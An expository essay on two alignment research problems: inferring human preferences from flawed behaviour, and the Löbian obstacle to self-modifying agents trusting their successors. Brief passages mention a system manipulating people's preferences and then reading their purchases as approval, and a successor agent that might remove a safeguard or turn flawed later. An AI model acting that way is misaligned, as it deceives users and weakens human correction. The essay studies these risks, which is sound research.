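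Another suggestion in the same discussion was to look for choices that leave someone plainly worse off. A man trades an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A, which leaves him where he started but without the E. He then trades the A for ten Es, which suggests that he values them and apparently neglected the small loss of the first one. But this conclusion depends on assuming that he gets nothing out of trading itself, and some people enjoy trading.

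*Resource rationality* might supply normative assumptions in a more principled way. It treats many biases as sensible ways of saving mental effort, which limits the errors a learner should expect people to make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered treating biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They thought this extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they don't.

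By the definitions used so far, adding normative assumptions is an escape, not a change of subject, because the goal is still to find out what the person wants. But designers then have to rely on claims about people that may be false. The learner will still treat an error as a preference wherever those claims misclassify it. Because the designers have stated the claims, however, critics can look for cases where they fail.

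### Settling for part of the answer

A learner could also accept that several reward functions fit the behaviour, and use only what they have in common. Skalse and Abate call this *partial identifiability*, and they calculated what remains uncertain under each standard model of behaviour. If a noisy-choice model is correct, a learner with unlimited data can work out how the person would rank every course of action in the environment where it observed her. If she is perfectly rational, it can generally work out only which courses are best. For example, if she always takes fruit when crisps and chocolate are also on offer, the learner can't tell whether she prefers crisps or chocolate.

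This escape can't replace the earlier ones. Without an assumption about the planner, every reward function fits the behaviour, and they have nothing in common. Even with such an assumption, what the fitting reward functions share may be of little use once circumstances change. Suppose a train runs on time half the time, and a woman's choices show that taking it is worth 5 to her on average, while the bus is worth 4. Arriving on time might be worth 10 to her and arriving late 0, or the reverse if she enjoys reading on the train. Both reward functions lead to the same choices. If the railway improves and the train is on time 90 per cent of the time, the train is worth 9 on the first reward function and 1 on the second, so her past choices don't settle whether the machine should put her on the bus.

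A small change in the train's punctuality can matter as much as a large one. Her choices also fit a value of 1,005 for arriving on time and −995 for arriving late, or −995 for arriving on time and 1,005 for arriving late. If the train becomes punctual 51 per cent of the time, it is worth 25 under the first pair of values and −15 under the second.

The same thing happens with the *discount rate*, which says how much less she cares about tomorrow than today. Suppose a machine assumes that she values each day at 90 per cent of the day before. It can't determine from her behaviour whether entering a shop today gives her an extra 900 units of value and leaving it tomorrow takes away 1,000, because the two cancel at that rate. At 91 per cent, the loss tomorrow is worth 910 today, so the visit leaves her 10 worse off.

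Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if any of the standard models of behaviour is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the outcomes of actions, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5. Two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated. The standard models also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but a large body of research suggests they don't.

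These are worst cases, and hardly anyone values a train's punctuality at a thousand units. A limit on how much a person could care would make the train example harmless, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in general, restricting the possible reward functions changes the results very little. Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems implies that a tiny error in observing someone's behaviour can produce the largest possible error in her inferred reward. This seems less alarming because the proof uses people who are almost indifferent. If the observer is off by two percentage points, someone who chooses tea over coffee 51 per cent of the time can appear to prefer coffee, but she will hardly mind getting it. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such cases.

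A learner can also go wrong when the person has made no mistake. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the model may be wrong about things other than human bias. If the shop had sold out of fruit and the machine had no record of this, it would wrongly infer from her choice of chocolate that she preferred it to fruit. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that errors about which options people had can be catastrophic.

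Partial identification replaces the original goal with a weaker one. The weaker goal is enough for a machine that restocks the same shelf for the same customers, as long as its noisy-choice model is sound, but not for one that will change the timetable. Skalse and Abate advise using such inferences cautiously, checking the learned reward and combining it with other sources of information.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

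Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target. They argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from their reasons and values, that some values have no common scale, and that preferences change with time and context. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as a further difficulty in learning biases and preferences together. In their view, an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role, as a good assistant or a good driver would, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They still allow reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale.

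*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a related reason for changing the target. It argues that preferences form partly through interaction with the AI system, so a system that aims only to satisfy them may do so by changing what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann had noticed the same problem in advertising, where a system can manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude from their purchases that they like it. Their framework can represent this as a manipulated planner with an unchanged reward, but it can also represent the buyers as liking the product, and their behaviour is consistent with both.

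Giving an assistant a role can remove the need to infer what a person wants, but the need returns when a request looks like a mistake. Suppose a woman orders chocolate from an online grocer every Friday. A preference learner has to work out whether she really wants it. An assistant whose standards are to fill the order, mention any product recall and not push extra goods can simply send the chocolate. But if she orders a hundred bars one Friday, a good assistant would ask whether she meant ten. To suspect an error, it needs some idea of what she usually wants, which it has to infer from her behaviour.

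The problem can also return when the system learns the standards. A system that learned from watching motorists might infer that good driving means slightly exceeding the speed limit. Avoiding this would require distinguishing drivers who were following a standard from those who were breaking one, which is much the same problem as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly avoid it by asking people to agree on the standards explicitly. But people often disagree about standards, and they can also be mistaken about them.

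Whether this changes the subject depends on what the learned values are for. For someone who wants a grocer's assistant that doesn't exploit its customers, the new target is arguably closer to the original concern than the old one, much as a good explication can improve on the concept it replaces. But Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to infer rewards partly because imitation isn't enough when a machine has to outperform people. If a machine is to plan a city better than its inhabitants could, somebody still has to say what would count as better for them. Replacing the target leaves that question open, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they don't offer a decisive argument for any single thesis.

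### What would justify an assumption

Evidence for an assumption about someone's mistakes has to come from outside the behaviour it is meant to explain. One source is tasks where the researcher already knows the goal. If people earn money for points in a game, nearly everyone will accept that they want points, and their play shows how they err in pursuing them. Skalse and Abate's theorem provides a test for the noisy-choice model, which is whether players take the best option most often in every situation. If they take the worse option 70 per cent of the time when it is the easiest to reach, nobody should use the model to interpret purchases at the till.

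Researchers would then have to show that the pattern carries over from games to ordinary life. They could start by using the errors in one set of tasks to predict those in another. Learning people's errors is also hard. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. Experiments of this kind also can't rule out a perfectly irrational player who hates money. Researchers have to assume that no such player exists, but that is much safer than assuming a value for β.

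Correcting a suspected mistake can also provide evidence. If the woman at the station misread the timetable, she should come earlier once somebody shows her the right line, but if she wanted to miss the train, she has no reason to. This again assumes, as most human advice does, that people generally do better by their own standards when they know more.

Evidence may also come from inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She might want his money, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call his bet. She could call for the money if she judged by her cards and expected to win, or to flatter him if she judged by his confidence and expected to lose. An observer who could read her decision procedure might see which estimate she used and whether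 she called because she expected to win or to lose. He would still need grounds for thinking that the part of her brain he had labelled "chance of winning" represented her estimate of that chance.

Agreement among human judges is some evidence that their judgements are right, but weaker evidence than it might seem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. They also cite research in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. Designers who rely on such judgements should therefore check whether the machine would act differently if other people had made them, or if the same people had made them on another day.

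## Whether new models of self-reference solve the problem of self-trust

A machine that has learned what people want could still lose that knowledge when it rewrites its own software or builds a replacement. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve such a change only if they can prove that it serves their goal. An agent *tiles*, like a pattern repeating across a floor, if it approves successors that closely resemble it and they approve successors of the same kind. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the most straightforward design from tiling, a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Löbian obstacle*.

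### How trust in one's own proofs proves too much

Suppose the delivery robot acts only after proving that an action will achieve its goal of delivering every parcel intact. It writes its proofs in a formal system, T, that includes ordinary arithmetic. The robot is considering building a successor that plans much better and also acts only on proofs in T.

The robot can't approve the successor by working out everything the successor will do, because a successor it could predict that well would be no smarter than the robot. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Vingean principle*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general that runs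 a whole war has to come up with strategies that nobody foresaw.

The robot must therefore reason in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

The second step causes the trouble. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The robot needs T to prove □φ → φ whenever φ is a sentence such as "taking the bridge achieves the goal". But according to Löb's theorem,

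if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

If T supported the second step for every action, it would prove that every action achieves the goal, including driving into a canal. If it supported the step for every sentence, it would prove that 0 = 1.

The proof of the theorem relies on three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable in T (the rule of necessitation). T proves that if it proves an implication and its premise, it also proves the conclusion (axiom K). And T proves that if it proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable in T (axiom 4). The proof also uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which Gödel's methods let us construct so that T proves ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if T proves ψ, then φ".

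1. By construction, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. By necessitation and axiom K, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Axiom 4 supplies □ψ → □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. The robot's trust in T supplies □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
5. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. By necessitation, T proves □ψ.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves φ.

None of these steps depends on whether φ is true.

The robot can still trust a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last robot can't approve a successor that uses any of these systems. A robot that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred successors in a row, but each one can prove less than the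 one before. An escape has to deal with this failure.

The obstacle also affects agents that are not theorem provers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* notes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of a few standard logics of knowledge and belief. In a logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as the robot's second step. If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, the logic becomes inconsistent. The paper presents two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency and argues that they still describe human-like knowledge and belief. Consistency alone does not show that an agent using either logic has grounds to approve a successor.

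### Whether a machine needs proof

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the problem applies to an outdated kind of machine. It argues that AI succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that an agent that picks the action that does best on average never has to prove anything about its successor. The book adds that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. It exempts pure mathematics, which matters here because a claim about what a program will do can be purely mathematical.

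Researchers had a practical reason to begin with proof. Engineers already use formal methods for software that must not fail, such as autopilots, and self-modification could demand even more reliability because errors accumulate. If each upgrade has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving a robot's goal, the chance that the goal survives a thousand upgrades is only about 37 per cent. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* accepts that practical agents will have to reason about their successors under uncertainty, but argues that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. MIRI was also trying to build self-trust into an existing theorem prover, though the work had been slow. Its reply to a grant reviewer, which Open Philanthropy published, explained that writing an idea out in code shows whether it raises problems that the theory missed.

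Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the motivating concern as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even if these are far more intelligent. That description does not require proof, so replacing proof with probability does not change the subject, as long as the agent still reasons reliably about its future versions.

### A button that nobody presses

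Some escapes keep the proofs and limit what the successor may do. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, lets the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept the second agent's judgement that a particular action is permissible, and Weaver had already solved that problem. For a machine that rewrites itself, he suggests this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code. The delivery robot might replace its route planner but not the part that releases its brakes.

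A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski's 2024 invitation to work on tiling, would accept a similar limit. He would assume that one level of the learning algorithm never changes, while everything the algorithm learns can become very powerful. He thought this could make an AI's good behaviour easier to establish, but agreed that the Löbian obstacle matters for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. Such a limit may be enough for most machines. But Weaver grants that he has converted the problem into another one, and preventing a robot from replacing its own core doesn't show that it could replace it safely.

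Other escapes are meant to stop the decline in strength directly. Weaver notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a given level of deductive power. The obvious way to build such a sequence is to give each agent a system that proves the next agent's system *sound*, meaning that everything the next system proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no system has to prove its own soundness. But this approach leads to the *procrastination paradox*.

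Suppose an infinite line of agents, one for each day, all want somebody to press a button on some day. Each agent does nothing if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it itself. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone because it has proved that a later agent will press it. Taking tomorrow's proofs to be sound, today's agent concludes that somebody will press the button after today in either case, so it does nothing. Every other agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

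Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, all of them have only *nonstandard models*, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In the button case, the theories can all be consistent because, in such a model, somebody presses the button on a day numbered by one of these extra numbers. But no such day ever comes, so the theories are wrong about the ordinary days on which agents have to act.

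Nobody will build infinitely many robots, and either of two changes easily removes the paradox from this example. If there is a last day, the last agent can't leave the button to anyone else. If pressing the button loses 10 per cent of its value with each day of delay, pressing it today is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses it. But discounting changes the goal, because a designer who wants humanity to survive indefinitely would have to accept that surviving for a very long time and then dying out is almost as good. Neither change repairs the reason the agents fail, which is that they believe something false about their successors. They believe it because of the trust that was supposed to let them approve those successors.

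By the first test, this escape blocks the original failure but allows a closely related one. Each agent can approve a successor as strong as itself, but only because all of them rely on false theories. An agent that needs true beliefs about its successors must settle for something weaker than a proof that every theory in the chain is sound.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues designed a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities.

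To see how this avoids contradiction, take a sentence that is true exactly when the system assigns it a probability below one half. If the system gave it 0.3 and knew this, the sentence would be true and should get 1. If the system gave it 0.7 and knew this, the sentence would be false and should get 0. At exactly one half, a contradiction arises only if the system knows its own probability exactly. Christiano's logic lets it know only that the probability lies in ranges such as 0.49 to 0.51, which doesn't settle whether the sentence is true. By giving up a tiny amount of self-knowledge, the system can talk about its own beliefs. But this logic also fails the button test, and according to Demski and colleagues it isn't computationally feasible.

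*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a computable but very slow method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. It works like a market in which each sentence has a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. The trillionth digit of π is fixed, but until someone computes it, a reasonable price for "the digit is 7" is about 0.1. The prices must be set so that no trader who follows an efficiently computable strategy, and who can lose only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits.

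Demski and colleagues explain why the condition takes this form. The usual justification of probability theory is that a bookmaker can extract money from anyone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability. This assumes that the bookmaker knows only what the reasoner knows and that both know every logical consequence of their beliefs. A reasoner with limited computing time will always miss some consequences, so Garrabrant and colleagues require only that nobody can easily exploit it.

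A reasoner of this kind comes to trust its own later beliefs. Suppose it learns that in a year it will give some sentence a probability of at least 0.8. It should give the sentence roughly 0.8 or more today, although it doesn't yet know which arguments will persuade it. If it systematically failed to, traders could profit by buying underpriced shares in such sentences today and selling them in a year. This is close to what the robot needed, because the earlier reasoner can trust a later one that may be far better informed, without predicting its thoughts. The trust also doesn't diminish with each generation.

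The first drawback is that the guarantee holds only in the limit. Errors shrink towards zero as the reasoner keeps thinking, but the theorem doesn't specify how large they are on any given day, which a robot needs to know when deciding whether to accept an upgrade. Early beliefs can be almost anything, as Demski and colleagues point out. The second drawback is that the theorem concerns beliefs, while the robot has to approve actions. A successor could predict accurately where the parcels will end up and still not want to deliver them. Even if the successor shares the robot's goal, the robot must also judge what would happen if the successor took actions that it will never take, and observing the world doesn't correct such judgements.

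Demski and Martín Soto tried to close this gap by adding further rationality conditions, so that a logical inductor could guide decisions. Demski and colleagues say the resulting decision theory was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

*Understanding Trust* therefore defines trust in terms of decisions. One agent *trusts* another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. The agents maximise expected utility and use *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

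A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows why updatelessness helps. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45. After heads, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason before the toss to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

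Demski and colleagues prove three main theorems, which they describe as sketches. The first covers an agent that chooses its whole *policy* at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. They assume a fair environment, where results depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it produces that behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one big calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made.

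A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it picks red. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem rules out such problems by assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

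The third theorem comes closest to the original problem. Suppose the robot will have to choose between a bridge and a ferry this afternoon and could hard-wire the choice now. It expects 7 from the bridge and 6 from the ferry, so hard-wiring the bridge is worth 7. If it leaves the choice open, its later self will pick whichever option is better by the standard they share. The robot doesn't know which option that will be, but it knows how its later self decides. If it expects at least 7 from that decision, it gains nothing by hard-wiring the bridge.

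The last step depends on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Roughly, the robot must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can evaluate now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is, and say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also applies only to modifications that change a single response. Demski and colleagues hope to weaken this restriction but expect some limit to remain, since an agent that changes itself permanently will never have seen all the consequences.

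*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, allows the robot to be slightly wrong about its later choices. If it undervalues them by 0.3, expecting only 6.7 in the example, it may hard-wire the bridge for a gain of 0.3. The follow-up proves that such an error carries over to the final result without growing. Tiling is guaranteed in the long run only if the error shrinks to zero as the robot learns, uniformly across all the modifications the robot could make. Whether any realistic learner achieves this is still open.

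By the first test, these theorems partly block the failure and partly assume it away. They remove the decline in strength, because the later agent uses the same decision rule as the earlier one and nobody has to prove a system sound. But they assume that the agent values its own future choices correctly, and this assumption largely replaces the proof of soundness. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, since an agent that doesn't *strictly prefer* to remove a safeguard may still remove it if it values keeping and removing it equally.

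The published critics add little to what Demski and colleagues say themselves. Demski and colleagues concede that the agent needs to reason about its own expectations, which standard probability theory does not handle, and that even the improved theorems they hope for would be "woefully unrealistic". Combining UDT with logical induction is also difficult, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns later except where it has a good reason not to. It isn't clear how to arrange this, because nobody has settled what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that supplies one definition, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs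 would make a better tiling theorem possible.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up more by accepting the Löbian obstacle and asking only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, instead of exact self-verification. It argues that language models lack an accurate model of how they process inputs, make errors and respond to changes in themselves. For somebody building language models, this may be a better question than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, since these models don't act on proofs. But trust over a limited period is less useful, because a system that approves each upgrade for a month has to renew its approval every month, and its small chances of error accumulate as the robot's did.

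### Agents that predict one another

The term "reflective agent" also refers to agents with a different problem, which is to predict other agents that are predicting them. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match while Bob wins if they differ. If each could compute exactly what the other was about to do, Alice would choose the same side as Bob and Bob would choose the opposite side from Alice, but no pair of choices does both.

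In a repeated game, each player can start with a prior over the other's strategies and update it from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in the 1990s that the players come to predict each other well if each prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other player's actual strategy. This condition is hard to meet. If Alice considers only a few simple strategies, Bob's response to his own list is a strategy that isn't on hers. If she considers every computable strategy, the best response to the whole set is generally not computable, so a Bob who plays it is still missing from her list. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to itself.

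*Reflective oracles* solve the problem of self-trust. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Given a program M and a probability p, it answers yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

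The random answers prevent the contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is exactly one half, where the oracle may answer yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time. In the coin game, Alice and Bob each end up showing heads half the time, which is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist.

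Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, considered the class of all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can generate. They proved that an agent with a suitable prior over this class can compute its best policy using the same oracle. The class therefore includes environments containing other such agents, and each agent gives the others a positive probability. Earlier impossibility results had suggested that only small classes could have this property. In Dardashti's terms, Leike and colleagues kept the goal and changed the mathematics, as did the physicists who found supersymmetry.

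They also found that an agent that maximises expected utility may never learn to act well in an unknown environment, for instance because it thinks exploring is too dangerous. Agents do approach a Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act on it for a while.

The main drawback of reflective oracles is that no program can compute them exactly. Some are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can keep revising its answers so that they approach the correct ones, but there is no general way to tell how close they are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect learning agent, isn't even limit-computable. The drawback is therefore moderate by the standards of this field, but serious for anyone building a system that needs an answer now.

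The agents also have to share one oracle. A game can have several equilibria, and each corresponds to a different oracle. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. If one robot's oracle has everybody keeping left and the other's has everybody keeping right, they collide. Giving all agents the same oracle chooses the equilibrium in advance, which real agents would have to do between themselves.

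*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to every computable game. Its class includes limit-computable strategies that approach a Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues also constructed an agent that predicts its own behaviour and has consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers a question that Elliot Catt and colleagues left open in 2023. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves the same problem with reflective oracles and with a variant of its own. But it notes that this self-predicting agent is still "decoupled", because it has a model of itself but does not treat itself as part of the environment. An agent that can rewrite its own code has to treat itself as part of the environment.

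None of this work claims to remove the Löbian obstacle, so it hasn't changed the subject. But anyone who offered it as an answer to the problem of self-trust would be changing the subject, for two reasons. The agents in the class are equally powerful, whereas the robot wants to approve a successor smarter than itself. An agent can also predict a successor's behaviour without having grounds to approve it.

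Reflective oracles also fail the button test. Suppose each agent asks the oracle whether a later agent will press the button, and must press it if the probability is below 1. Every day, the oracle can answer that a later agent is certain to press it, so no agent has to. If none does, no answer about any single day shows that the oracle was wrong.

### What would show that self-modification is safe

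Taken together, the failures above imply several requirements for a result that deals with the original worry. The agent must approve successors whose actions it can't work out in advance, and the line of successors must be able to continue indefinitely without each one reasoning less powerfully than the last. When agents share a task that only one of them needs to do, such as pressing the button, one of them must do it. The proof must also cover permanent changes to the agent's code and apply to an agent with limited computing time.

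If the agent relies on probabilities, the total chance of error across all generations would have to stay below a stated bound. A constant error rate of one in a thousand isn't enough, as the example of a thousand upgrades showed. If the first upgrade has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds one in 500. But the tenth upgrade must then have less than a one in 500,000 chance of going wrong, and it is hard to see how the agent could be that confident without something close to proof.

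The agent must also be able to reject successors. A robot that approves every successor avoids the Löbian obstacle, so researchers should offer a robot flawed successors as well as sound ones. One flawed successor might deliver parcels faster by throwing them over fences, and another might work perfectly until it builds a successor of its own. The robot should reject both and still accept a better planner whose routes it couldn't have found. It should also preserve its willingness to let people correct it, since an agent that satisfies a tiling theorem preserves its mistakes as well as its good qualities. Demski and colleagues treat the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI as a separate application of tiling, and perhaps a more important one than an AI's trust in itself.
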